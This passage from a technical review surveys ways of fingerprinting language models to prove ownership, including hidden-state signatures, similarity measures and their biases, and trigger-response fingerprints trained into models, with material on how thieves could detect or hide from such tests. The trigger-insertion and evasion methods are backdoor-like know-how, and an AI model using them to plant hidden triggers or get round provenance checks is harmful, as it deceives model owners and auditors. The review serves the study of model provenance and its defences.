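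The owner collects one fact per bit, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and keeps only those that the model completes correctly with high confidence. For fact $i$, the owner draws two random directions at right angles to each other, $v_0^{(i)}$ for a 0 and $v_1^{(i)}$ for a 1. The next step is to find a small offset $\delta_i$ to the hidden state of "Paris" at a chosen layer, so that the hidden state points towards the direction for the desired bit while the model still answers "France". The offset minimises

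$$-\log P(o_i \mid s_i, r_i;\ h_i+\delta_i) + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}(y_i \,\|\, p_i) + \lambda_2\,\lVert p_i - y_i\rVert^2.$$

The first term keeps the right answer $o_i$ likely, given the subject $s_i$ and the relation $r_i$. In the other two terms, $p_i$ measures how closely the shifted hidden state aligns with each of the 128 directions, and $y_i$ is 1 for the desired direction and 0 for the rest.

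Finally, the owner changes the weights so that the model produces these offsets by itself. SEAL borrows a formula from model editing, a technique for changing single facts in a model without retraining it:

$$\Delta = \Big(\sum_i \delta_i k_i^\top\Big)\Big(C + \sum_i k_i k_i^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the input that the edited matrix receives for subject $i$, and $C$ summarises the matrix's inputs on ordinary text, so that the edit affects how the model processes such text as little as possible. The whole process takes about five minutes for 64 bits.

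With white-box access, the owner reads the signature by running each subject through the suspect model and checking which of the two directions its hidden state is closer to. An unrelated model should match each bit with probability one half, and all 64 with probability $2^{-64}$. This calculation is sound only if the owner fixed the directions before seeing the suspect model, because someone who chose them afterwards could make any model match.

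Dai and colleagues tested SEAL on six models after fine-tuning, distillation, 8-bit quantisation and merging. With white-box access, the share of wrong bits never exceeded 0.95%, though their introduction gives this figure as an average. A black-box version, which reads the signature from the logits of selected tokens, got up to 4.1% of bits wrong after merging. Their recommended rule accepts only a perfect match, so a single wrong bit would cause a true claim to be rejected. This is needlessly strict, because allowing one wrong bit in 64 raises the chance of a coincidental match only to about 4 in $10^{18}$.

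An important limit of these tests is that the simulated attacker changed only layers 5 to 10 by default, whereas ordinary full fine-tuning changes every layer. The harm is also not quite negligible. With 64 bits, scores on 15 benchmarks changed by 0.022 on average, and the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by 0.045. With 512 bits, the average change was 0.058.

SEAL's protection depends on keeping the facts and directions secret. The signature is meant to be durable because a thief who wants to keep the model's knowledge must also keep the signature. But SEAL itself changes the hidden state for "Paris" while leaving the answer "France" intact, and a thief who knew the facts could do the same again.

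SEAL also depends on the coordinates that REEF discards. Shuffling the positions in the hidden states would scramble a white-box reading, and pruning that shortens the states would prevent one unless they were converted in some way. The paper's five kinds of attack include neither. An owner could try to undo a shuffle first. For a related scheme, *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) proposes doing this by aligning the suspect model's weights with the original's before reading the signature.

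That scheme applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel subnetworks. It encodes the signature in the choice of subnetworks, which the owner can inspect directly with white-box access. The method accepts a decoded part of the signature only if that part matches the suspect model better than it matches the unmarked original, which reduces the risk of detecting a signature in a model that never had one.

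## Checking that similar representations mean shared ancestry

REEF treats a high similarity score as evidence that one model descends from another. This inference is sound only if the score measures similarity correctly and if models trained separately usually get low scores. In October 2026, Tang and colleagues argued in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that both assumptions can fail.

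### Why unrelated random numbers can score 0.976

Tang and colleagues filled two matrices with independent random numbers from a normal distribution. Each matrix had 200 rows and 8,192 columns, as if two models had each produced hidden states of 8,192 numbers for 200 texts. Because the matrices were unrelated, their similarity should have been close to 0, but ordinary CKA gave 0.976.

The Gram matrices explain this. Suppose there are $n$ texts and $d$ numbers per hidden state. A diagonal entry of a Gram matrix is the dot product of a row with itself, a sum of $d$ squares that average 1, so it is about $d$. An off-diagonal entry is the dot product of two different random rows. It averages 0, and its square averages $d$.

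In CKA's sum of matching products, the $n$ diagonal entries contribute about $nd^2$, while the off-diagonal products have random signs and mostly cancel. CKA then divides by the size of the matrices, where squares can't cancel. The squared entries of one matrix add up to about $nd^2 + n(n-1)d$, or roughly $nd(d+n)$. Hence

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{nd^2}{nd(d+n)} = \frac{d}{d+n}.$$

For 200 texts and 8,192 numbers per text, this is 8192/8392, or 0.976. With so many dimensions, each text resembles only itself in both models, and CKA counts that trivial agreement as similarity. Random data with REEF's 200 texts and Llama 2 7B's 4,096 numbers per text would score 0.953. Lowering that score to 0.1 would require about 37,000 texts.

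The remedy is to leave out the diagonal. With $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ for the two Gram matrices after setting their diagonals to zero, and $k_i$ and $l_i$ for the sums of their $i$-th rows, Tang and colleagues replace HSIC by an unbiased estimate:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} - \frac{2}{n-2}\sum_i k_i l_i + \frac{\left(\sum_i k_i\right)\left(\sum_i l_i\right)}{(n-1)(n-2)}\right].$$

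The first term sums the products without the diagonal, and the other two replace the centring step. The random matrices now score 0.001.

Real hidden states are much less affected, because they vary mainly along a few directions and the products of different texts' hidden states are often large. When Tang and colleagues reran REEF on real models, the correction lowered the average score of unrelated pairs only from 0.718 to 0.646, so most of the similarity remained. The correction is still worth using because it takes almost no extra computation.

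### Separately trained models can be alike

For their second objection, Tang and colleagues compared seven models, none of which descends from another: Falcon3-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen3-1.7B and the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5. They used 200 TruthfulQA items and the corrected form of CKA. The 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. The REEF paper treats scores below 0.5 as low, and no pair scored that low.

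To test whether shared architecture caused the similarity, Tang and colleagues replaced all the weights in the seven models with random ones, and the average score fell to 0.46. Much of that 0.46 may arise because even an untrained network gives somewhat similar hidden states to texts that share words. Training added about 0.23, which they attribute to convergence, meaning that models trained on similar text for similar tasks come to represent it in similar ways. Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, from the same developer, had the highest score, at 0.798, but Llama 3.1 and Mistral, from different companies, still scored 0.774.

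The team then followed REEF's settings more closely, using layer 18 and each item's last token, and added the instruction-tuned version of each model, which gave seven related pairs and 84 unrelated ones. With ordinary CKA, the related pairs averaged 0.843 and the unrelated ones 0.718, and every unrelated pair scored above 0.5. After correction, the averages fell to 0.801 and 0.646, but the two groups still overlapped. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B scored 0.685 with Qwen2.5-7B and only 0.674 with its own instruction-tuned version. The high average across all unrelated pairs is more worrying than this mix-up, which is unlikely to lead to a false accusation because one company made all three models.

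### Why the original REEF scores were so much lower

Zhang and colleagues had reported an average of only 0.2361 for unrelated models across layers, and 0.2223 at layer 18. Neither the choice of data set nor the bias explains the gap, because both teams used 200 TruthfulQA items and calculated their layer-18 averages with ordinary CKA.

The choice of layer is also an unlikely cause. Layer 18 is past the middle of a 32-layer model such as Llama 2 7B but well before the middle of the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B, and comparing different relative depths should lower the similarity of unrelated models rather than raise it. The main text of the REEF paper doesn't specify which token's hidden state it uses, but Zeng and colleagues' reproduction also used the last token, so the choice of token probably doesn't explain the difference either.

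The two studies differed more in the models they compared. Zhang and colleagues compared suspects mainly with Llama 2 7B, which is absent from Tang and colleagues' unrelated pairs. A rerun by a third team points to this difference. In *SELF*, Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025) compared Llama 2 7B with seven unrelated models at layer 18, using 200 items from each of five data sets.

| Text | REEF score, seven unrelated models | MPT-7B alone |
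|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.19 to 0.24 | 0.21 |
| ConfAIde (privacy) | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.24 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.52 |
| ToxiGen (statements about minorities) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.55 |
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.59 to 0.68 | 0.62 |

The low TruthfulQA scores are therefore reproducible for Llama 2, but they depend heavily on the text. The original paper's scores for the merged model FuseLLM implied a similarity of 0.60 to 0.64 between Llama 2 and MPT. In the last column, the SST2 score falls in that range but the TruthfulQA score does not, so Zhang and colleagues may have tested FuseLLM on text other than TruthfulQA.

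It is still unclear why Llama 2 looks so distinctive on TruthfulQA. A few items may produce unusually large hidden states in it and so dominate its Gram matrix. A model without this peculiarity would then score low against Llama 2, while a descendant that inherited it would score close to 1, even if much else had changed. Tang and colleagues' results for Llama 2 fit this pattern, since its six fine-tuned descendants all scored at least 0.995, far above the average for related pairs in the other families. Two versions of the same pruned descendant scored 0.67 and 0.9992, and the only known difference between them is some further fine-tuning. A tester could check this explanation by removing the items with the longest hidden states and recomputing the scores.

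But a peculiarity of Llama 2 would not explain everything, because Zhang and colleagues reported low similarity between InternLM-7B and InternLM2-7B, two generations from another developer. Zhang, Xu and Zheng also ran REEF on a larger pool that contains both Llama 2 and newer models such as Llama 3.1, but they give only overall results, not scores for individual pairs, so the conflict remains partly unexplained.

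### The same data without shared weights

If convergence comes from similar training text, models trained on identical text should be especially alike. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, published in August, tested this with a measure based on predicted words. They gave each model 250 fixed prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and took the hidden state near the end of the network. The model's output matrix turned that state into token scores, and they kept the 20 highest-scoring tokens. For two models' token sets $A$ and $B$, the overlap is

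$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two sets of 20 tokens that share ten contain 30 distinct tokens, so their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33. Because some tokens are likely after almost any prompt, the team also measured the overlap between answers to different prompts and subtracted it.

| Relationship between the models | Pairs | Mean overlap | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
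| Fine-tuned from a documented base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two sizes of one model family | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| None documented | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The first row compares different sizes of Pythia, a set of models that EleutherAI trained separately on the same text. These models overlap with each other at least as much as the fine-tuned models overlap with their bases. Three pairs per row are too few to rank the two groups, but other models also suggest that shared training data increases overlap. GPT-NeoX-20B, RWKV-4 and Cerebras-GPT were all trained on the Pile, the text collection used for Pythia. Their corrected overlaps with Pythia, measured at the final output, were 0.43, 0.43 and 0.35, compared with 0.15 for models with no documented relationship. Cerebras-GPT has a different developer and tokenizer from Pythia, and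 RWKV-4 is not a transformer, unlike nearly all the other models in these tests.

The similarity also appears too early to come only from both models knowing the right answers. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models already had a corrected overlap of 0.25, even though the correct answer was among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of factual prompts.

The fine-tuned models in the second row of the table are the R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by training Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. They are unusually far from their bases. Ordinary instruction tuning changes the predictions much less. Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version overlap by 0.81, while no identical-data pair in the main pool exceeds 0.51. An overlap of 0.8 is therefore good evidence of descent. At 0.4 or 0.5, a tester can't distinguish a heavily modified copy from a model that merely learned from the same text.

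Wu and colleagues also used the measure to look for the base model of each of five R1 distillations among 33 candidates. The true base ranked in the top two every time but first only once. They recommend the method for narrowing down candidates and warn against using it alone as proof of a model's training history. The measure compares predicted words, so it doesn't directly explain REEF's scores, which compare internal representations. But the separately trained 1.5-Pints models, which shared data but no weights, scored almost 0.8 on REEF, so shared data seems to make both predictions and representations more similar.

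### LeaFBench and a comparison with SELF

Because results depend so much on the choice of models, rival methods need to be tested on the same ones. Shao and colleagues built a benchmark for this in 2025, called LeaFBench. It contains 149 model instances made from seven base models with 13 kinds of modification. Some modifications change the weights, such as fine-tuning, quantisation and merging. Others change only how the model runs, for example by adding a system prompt or letting it look up documents before it answers. *Reading Between the Lines* and *SetPrint* (2026) both used LeaFBench to compare black-box methods. *SetPrint* compares how two models' answers change when the tester alters the same queries.

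Zhang, Xu and Zheng used 65 of the instances to compare REEF with SELF, their own white-box method, and with ICS, the older method of comparing weights. The rest presumably have the same weights as these 65 but run differently.

| Method | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| REEF | 0.878 | 62.7% |
| ICS | 0.987 | 88.8% |
| SELF | 0.986 | 97.9% |

REEF does far better than chance here, but a tester who allows a false-match rate of at most 1% would miss more than a third of the derived models.

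A rival team ran this comparison, and people usually get better results from their own method than from someone else's. The team also chose SELF's threshold to maximize its accuracy on LeaFBench, which inflates the reported accuracy of 99.6% but doesn't affect the two measures in the table. Other rivals have found higher AUCs for REEF, including Zeng and colleagues, who found 0.968. Even so, ICS did well in the same run, which suggests that methods based on weights have a real advantage in telling separately trained models apart.

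SELF looks at the attention layers, where the model decides how much each token should draw on the tokens before it. It uses two weight matrices from each of these layers, the query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$. A thief could disguise them by shuffling the positions of the hidden state with a permutation $P$ and mixing the columns with an invertible matrix $C$, without changing the model's answers:

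$$\hat W_Q = P W_Q C, \qquad \hat W_K = P W_K C^{-\top}.$$

In the product of the two matrices, $C$ cancels:

$$\hat W_Q \hat W_K^\top = P\,W_Q W_K^\top P^\top.$$

The permutation only reorders rows and columns, so it doesn't change the singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches space along its main directions. The disguise also leaves the eigenvalues of $W_Q^\top W_K$ unchanged. SELF takes the 256 largest of each kind from the first eight layers, treats each list as a vector and scales it to length 1, then adds up the absolute differences between two models. It counts a total below 24 as a match.

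In the first test, derivatives of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5-7B had distances of up to 21.0, and unrelated models had distances of 34.5 or more. A pruned descendant of Llama 2 was much closer to the threshold, at 23.3. On LeaFBench, SELF and the other two methods all missed a merged model that contained only a small share of TinyLlama's weights.

SELF needs no test texts, so an accuser can't choose texts that make two models look alike. With REEF, someone could accuse an unrelated developer of copying Llama 2 by reporting only the SST2 score. HuRef, the method behind ICS, uses a selection of input tokens. Zhang, Xu and Zheng attacked it by searching for tokens that made Llama 2 7B and the unrelated Qwen1.5-7B look similar. After 100 rounds, the similarity had risen from 28% to 95% with no change to either model. Fixing the test inputs in advance would prevent both kinds of manipulation.

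### Comparing changes in attention

*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, April 2026) keeps CKA but applies it to changes in attention instead of hidden states. The tester writes 60 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "parallel lines never intersect" and "parallel lines always intersect". Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and for each prompt, each head produces a table of how much every token draws on each earlier one. The method subtracts the first prompt's table from the second's and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference. The values from all heads and layers form one row per prompt pair, and CKA compares the two models' sets of rows.

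The paper's summary reports scores above 0.98 for related models and below 0.22 for unrelated ones. The separation was less clear in its larger test, which had 36 related and 33 unrelated models. With a threshold of 0.25, AttnDiff found all the related models but had a precision of 0.8182, implying eight false matches. With a threshold of 0.9, it made no false matches but missed eight related models.

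Another result suggests that unrelated models can score much higher. FuseLLM scored 0.9962 with Llama 2 and 0.7851 with MPT. Given the geometry of CKA, these scores imply that Llama 2 and MPT would score at least 0.73 with each other on the same prompts, although neither descends from the other. This is close to the average of 0.751 that Tang and colleagues found for unrelated models using AttnDiff.

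The bias may contribute to this. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so AttnDiff describes each prompt pair with 3,072 numbers, and it uses only 60 pairs. Independent random data of that size would score 0.98. AttnDiff also found that using 15 pairs or fewer produced high scores between unrelated models.

In the team's own comparison, AttnDiff and REEF performed almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.9883 and 0.9867. REEF produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.5. All the related models in that test were derived from Llama 2 7B, the model on which REEF had already performed well.

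### Comparing how representations change from layer to layer

TrFP, Tang and colleagues' own proposal, measures how much each layer changes the hidden state. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the hidden state of a text's last token before layer $l$. TrFP records three numbers for every text and layer:

$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(l)}\rVert}{\lVert h^{(l)}\rVert}, \qquad \delta^{(l)} = \rho^{(l)}-\rho^{(l-1)}, \qquad e^{(l)} = \lVert h^{(l+1)}-h^{(0)}\rVert.$$

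The first, $\rho$, is the size of the layer's change relative to its input. If the hidden state has length 10 and the layer adds a vector of length 2, $\rho$ is 0.2. The second is the change in $\rho$ from the previous layer, and the third is the total distance the hidden state has moved since the start. Since all three depend only on lengths, shuffling the positions doesn't change them.

For each layer, TrFP subtracts the average over all texts, so the remaining values show which texts change the hidden state more or less than usual. It then puts the three numbers on a common scale, matches the two models' layers by relative depth, and averages the cosine similarity over texts and layers.

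Tang and colleagues tested TrFP and five other methods on 56 models from the seven families. All methods used a threshold of 0.5.

| Method | Mean, related pairs | Mean, unrelated pairs | Related pairs detected | Unrelated pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7% | 0% |
| ICS | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9% | 0% |
| REEF | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100% | 100% |
| CREF | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100% | 97.9% |
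| AttnDiff | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100% | 0% |

CREF, from 2026, looks for directions in the hidden states that correspond to chosen concepts and uses CKA to compare models' responses along those directions. Haiyong Tang and Hanzhou Wu worked on CREF before TrFP, and the fact that they published such a poor result for it makes the criticism of the other CKA methods more credible.

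However, the fixed threshold exaggerates the differences. AttnDiff's averages are far enough apart that a threshold near 0.9 might work much better. A lower threshold for ICS might catch the pairs it missed without adding false matches, because its scores for unrelated models average almost zero. The 0.5 threshold happens to suit TrFP, which gets a perfect result, but comparing AUCs would have been fairer.

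PCS and ICS, which compare weights directly, gave unrelated models the lowest scores. Separately trained models can develop similar representations, but apparently not similar weights. But PCS and ICS work poorly after heavy further training. In the same paper, ICS gave only 0.0159 for Llemma, a true descendant of Llama 2, while TrFP gave 0.9995.

Tang and colleagues argue that TrFP can tell separately trained models apart because each layer's weights determine its updates. But the same weights also determine the representations, since each hidden state is the starting state plus all the updates so far. The support for TrFP therefore comes from its test results, which are good. In a smaller check with Qwen2.5-14B as the source, TrFP still told separately trained models apart on five kinds of text.

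The pool did not include two models known to have been trained on exactly the same data. The same texts might cause unusually large updates in two such models, just as the Pythia models assign high probability to the same words. Scoring the Pythia models with TrFP would show whether it can distinguish shared data from shared weights.

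## Measuring how noticeable a fingerprint is

An owner with black-box access has to run the ownership test through a service that the thief controls. A thief who recognises the test can refuse to answer it or change the answer. REEF avoids this problem because it has no trigger, but an injected fingerprint can show in four places:

- the query, if it looks unlike what ordinary users type
- the response, if it is strange in itself, doesn't fit the question or keeps coming back
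- the model's confidence, if the model is far surer of the target response than of ordinary answers
- the weights, if they single out the tokens that the owner used

Most published tests examine the query, usually by its perplexity.

### The perplexity of a query

To compute a text's perplexity, a language model reads it one token at a time. For a text of $n$ tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})\Big).$$

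A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens. Suppose a trigger has 12 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 1/32,000, the same as a uniform guess over Llama 2's vocabulary. The natural logarithm of each probability is about −10.37, so the perplexity is $e^{10.37}$, or about 32,000. Ordinary instructions have perplexities in the tens to hundreds.

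Because perplexity is an average, one odd token hardly shows in an otherwise normal message. If eleven tokens have a probability of 1/10 and the twelfth has 1/32,000, the perplexity is only about 20. Readable text around a secret string lowers the perplexity in the same way.

*CTCC* gives average perplexities under two scoring models, GPT-2 and Llama 3 8B Instruct. The instruction sets Alpaca and Dolly represent ordinary use.

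| Input | GPT-2 | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 124 | 48 |
| Dolly | 173 | 166 |
| CTCC | 74 | 79 |
| Chain & Hash | 168 | 86 |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 245 | 1,048 |
| ProFLingo, for Llama 2 | 5,296 | 11,249 |
| ProFLingo, for Mistral | 5,718 | 11,214 |

Under Llama 3 Instruct, the triggers of CTCC and Chain & Hash score between the two sets of ordinary instructions. Instructional Fingerprinting, which uses strings of rare characters, scores six times as high as Dolly. ProFLingo scores far higher still. It leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches for prompts that make the original model give abnormal answers, with no criterion that favors readable text.

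Instructional Fingerprinting stands out much less when GPT-2 computes the perplexity. Its score is only 1.4 times Dolly's, about the ratio between Dolly and Alpaca. The tokenizers probably explain much of this difference. GPT-2 splits most Chinese characters into several pieces, and the later pieces are easier to predict than the first, which lowers the average. Llama 3 has single tokens for many of these characters, so it has to predict each of those in one step. Perplexities are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model computed them.

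Averages also don't show how widely scores vary, which matters because a service has to judge each message separately. If one in 20 Dolly instructions scored above 1,000, a service that rejected every message as odd as an Instructional Fingerprinting trigger would also turn away many real users. Whole distributions are more informative. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plots them for ordinary inputs, short English triggers and garbled triggers. The English triggers closely matched ordinary inputs, while the garbled ones scored much higher. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) compares real user queries with 128 triggers from RoFL, another method that searches for unusual prompts. The two groups hardly overlapped when scored with the small model Llama 3.2 1B.

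*KinGuard* reports scores of 1,048 for Instructional Fingerprinting, 86 for Chain & Hash and 11,249 for ProFLingo. These are too close to CTCC's figures to be an independent measurement. KinGuard's own score, 14.57, is for the stories it trains into the model. Stories tend to score low because each sentence helps predict the next, so the short questions an owner would actually send may score higher.

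There seems to be no published perplexity for UTF, so its visibility is inferred from how its triggers are built. CTCC calls UTF detectable by perplexity in its introduction but leaves it out of its table. *FPEdit* groups UTF with the garbled triggers but plots the group as a whole, not UTF separately. Cai and colleagues did not measure visibility.

The inference is fairly safe when the source model does the scoring. A UTF trigger is a random sequence of tokens, and if those tokens are under-trained, the model has learned to give them low probability. The score could exceed 32,000, because a model can give a token less probability than a uniform distribution would. Another scoring model could produce a much lower score, because a different tokenizer would split a string such as " Mediabestanden" into more familiar pieces. Scoring a few UTF triggers with two or three models would settle the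 question in minutes.

### The response, the confidence and the weights

A natural query does little to hide a fingerprint if the response reveals it. Three papers from January 2026 test the response with token forcing. The tester sends the model a single token from the vocabulary, either by itself, following the marker that opens a text, or inside the usual chat template. The model counts as detected if any known fingerprint response appears even once.

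The papers agree on 100% detection for Instructional Fingerprinting and 50% for Chain & Hash. Xu, Zhao and colleagues report no detection for either version of DNF, which is informative because DNF has a fixed response that could have appeared. The third paper, *ForgetMark* (2026), makes a model forget chosen facts instead of teaching it a response. It lists its own rate as 0% "by construction", since there is no fixed string to find. KinGuard's rate is 0% for a similar reason, because its owner compares the meaning of answers.

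Token forcing works only for a tester who knows the fingerprint response. It is a good check for an owner before release, but it overstates a thief's ability to find the fingerprint, because the thief would have to notice one strange answer among many normal ones. How often the response appears also depends on the prompt. Russinovich and colleagues describe a fingerprint response that appeared three times in 10,000 outputs from an empty prompt, and more often when the prompt began with "#".

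*LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) reports a test that is closer to the thief's position. GPT-5-mini judged whether a query or a reply belonged to an ownership test, without being tailored to any one method. It wrongly flagged fewer than 3% of ordinary Alpaca queries and replies. It caught both the queries and the replies of Instructional Fingerprinting, but none of the queries and relatively few of the replies from two methods that use natural language, Scalable Fingerprinting and the paper's own. All the fingerprinted replies came from one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

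Judging queries and replies separately can miss a mismatch between them. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2025) point out in *ImF* that Chain & Hash may pair an ordinary question with an unrelated answer such as "OK", which looks odd only when the two are read together. Their method, ImF, first writes a fluent answer that hides the owner's identity, using a form of steganography in which each choice among likely next words encodes part of a secret message. A language model then writes a question that this text could plausibly answer.

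A thief who runs the model can read its probabilities, which can reveal even a well-matched pair. Nasery, Contente and colleagues found that fingerprinted models are much more confident on fingerprint queries than on ordinary ones, because training made them memorise the pairs. They list this as a weakness of five of the ten methods they examined, including ImF and Chain & Hash. Training the pairs less thoroughly is not an easy fix, because the model then forgets them sooner under later fine-tuning. The study did not cover UTF or CTCC, but UTF probably produces very high confidence, because it trains for 30 passes over copies of a single pair. High confidence alone does not prove that a query is a fingerprint, because models are also very confident on some ordinary questions, such as what the capital of France is.

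The table shows which places each paper tested. A dash means that the paper reports no measurement.

| Work | Query | Response | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CTCC* | Perplexity | – | – |
| *KinGuard*, *ForgetMark*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues | Perplexity | Token forcing | – |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | AI judge | AI judge | – |
| Nasery, Contente and colleagues | Perplexity | Word statistics | Output probabilities |
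| *Construction-Driven Injection* | Perplexity, language identifiers | – | – |
| Cai and colleagues, *The Shape of Ownership* | – | – | – |

None of these papers measures how visible a fingerprint is in the weights. This is a serious gap for UTF, because anyone with a copy of the model can list the candidate tokens. There is no such list for CTCC, because its triggers consist of common words.

### Why rare tokens are both useful and conspicuous

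UTF's tokens are rare, which helps protect the fingerprint from later fine-tuning. Their rarity also makes them noticeable, because real users almost never type them.

*Construction-Driven Injection* (July 2026) measured both sides of this trade-off for three other kinds of trigger. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on Alpaca and recorded the average size of the gradient on the embedding rows of each trigger's tokens. A large gradient means that ordinary fine-tuning tends to change those rows a lot.

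| Trigger | Mean perplexity | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|
| English phrases | 153 | 0.072 |
| Words from several languages | 96 | 0.0030 |
| Rare characters (Instructional Fingerprinting) | 1,302 | 0.00021 |

During fine-tuning, the gradients for the tokens of the English phrases are about 340 times larger than those for the tokens of the rare-character triggers, but the rare-character triggers have perplexities far above Alpaca's mean of 89. The mixed-language triggers do well on both measures. The paper describes their gradient as near the average for the whole vocabulary, though it is more than five times that average. The experiment did not include UTF, whose tokens would probably have gradients at least as small as those of the rare characters.

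The gradient covers only the embedding rows, but a fingerprint also depends on layers that process every text, where rarity may help less. Russinovich and colleagues found that fingerprints with random-token questions kept working under changed instructions after training with as few as six different instructions, while those with natural questions needed more.

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *From Construction to Injection*, found the opposite, that a rare trigger can be less durable, when they injected the fingerprint by model editing instead of fine-tuning. After they set 40% of the weights in a Llama model to zero, mixed-language triggers still worked 90% of the time and English phrases 91%, but gibberish triggers worked only 35% of the time. They attribute this to the difficulty of localising an edit when the trigger has such an unusual form.

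### Ordinary questions and mixed languages

Plain English makes a query look normal but increases the risk of false activation. FPEdit uses short phrases in capitals, such as "MODEL OWNER" with the response "MICROSOFT". When Li and colleagues put such phrases at the end of other sentences, models fingerprinted with three existing editing methods gave the target response 59% to 68% of the time. Phrases in lower case still triggered it about 5% to 6% of the time. Few users end a sentence with "TAXONOMIC GENUS" in capitals, so the rate in real use should be much lower.

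Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, use whole questions and make the answers natural too. For each question, the owner ranks the possible next tokens by the source model's probability and excludes the most likely ones, until those excluded add up to 80%. The owner then draws the response at random from the next three. Suppose the question is "What is the official language of Germany?" and the model gives 70% to "German", 15% to "The", 3% to "Deutsch", 2% to "Germany" and 1% to "It". The first two reach 85%, so the response is one of the other three. (The question and the answer "Deutsch" are the paper's example, but the probabilities are invented.)

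Across all the fingerprints, the chosen responses had an average probability of 1.4% before training. These responses are unusual but not absurd, so the model has to change less to learn them. The training also moves the weights back towards the original after every step and mixes in text written by the original model. The team used this method to put 24,576 fingerprints into Llama 3.1 8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods could, with little loss on benchmarks. Each public test reveals a fingerprint, but an owner with that many still has others to use.

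This method does more harm to the model than random triggers do. When the responses were random tokens, natural questions lowered benchmark scores more than strings of random tokens did, because changing how a model answers real questions interferes with its normal use. Plausible responses reduce this damage, but they are less distinctive. An unrelated model could also answer "Deutsch", so the owner needs many matches, whereas a single absurd answer might have been persuasive. Anyone who happens to ask one of the questions gets a worse answer. The fingerprints also remain visible in the model's confidence, because training turns an answer with a probability of about 1% into the most likely answer. Nasery, Contente and colleagues include this method among the five with that weakness.

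Code-mixing combines words from several languages in one sentence to make a query that people rarely write but that is predictable to a model. Li and colleagues translate some words of an English sentence into other languages, keep the versions that are mixed enough, and choose the one with the lowest perplexity. Their models never gave the target response by accident, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the test sentences contained the English phrases. For these models, the test was therefore whether a translation of the trigger would set off the response, while the models with English triggers were tested on their exact triggers.

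*Construction-Driven Injection* starts from a sentence in one of 12 languages, including Bengali, Thai and Turkish, and replaces nouns with words from other languages. It accepts a replacement if the new word scores higher for isolation in meaning, which is the average distance from the word's embedding to its nearest neighbours, divided by the number of tokens in the word. The method also borrows grammar, such as word order, from a second language.

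The resulting triggers have a mean perplexity of 96, slightly below the 104 of the earlier code-mixed triggers. Only the earlier method selects for low perplexity, so the reason for the difference isn't obvious, but the team attributes it to its choice of words and grammar.

Perplexity is also the wrong measure for the most obvious oddity of these triggers, their mix of languages. The team therefore ran two language-identification programs, which flagged 37% of the bare triggers as mixed or in the wrong language. When the team placed the trigger inside a question written mostly in one language, the rate fell to 4%, close to the 3% for natural questions. The team calls these figures preliminary. They are also little help in judging how noticeable the triggers would be on a service whose customers write almost entirely in English, where even a natural question in Bengali would be unusual.

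This design makes the fingerprint somewhat less durable, as the larger gradients suggest, and dependent on how well the model knows the languages. Pruning 40% of the weights reduced the success rate to between 9% and 18% on the three models tested, although the rival methods did worse.

### Signals spread over many answers

Another way to avoid a conspicuous response is to put a very weak signal into many ordinary ones. Gloaguen and colleagues do this with a word-choice watermark that the model produces only in a chosen domain, and their main example is French.

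This method builds on the red-green watermark. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens, and the watermark makes the green ones slightly more likely. The owner trains the model to imitate this behaviour on French text. On other text, the training penalises any token that becomes more likely than it was in the original model.

To test a suspect model, the owner asks many questions in French, joins the answers and counts the green tokens. If $\gamma$ is the share expected by chance and $\hat\gamma$ the share observed among $n$ tokens, the test score is, apart from a small correction,

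$$Z = \frac{\hat\gamma - \gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}}.$$

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and the model picks green tokens 52% of the time. In one answer of 200 tokens, $Z$ is 0.57, which could easily be chance. Across 1,000 such answers, $Z$ is about 18. A signal too weak to notice in one answer can therefore be very strong evidence across many. The team used 1,000 questions with answers of up to 200 tokens.

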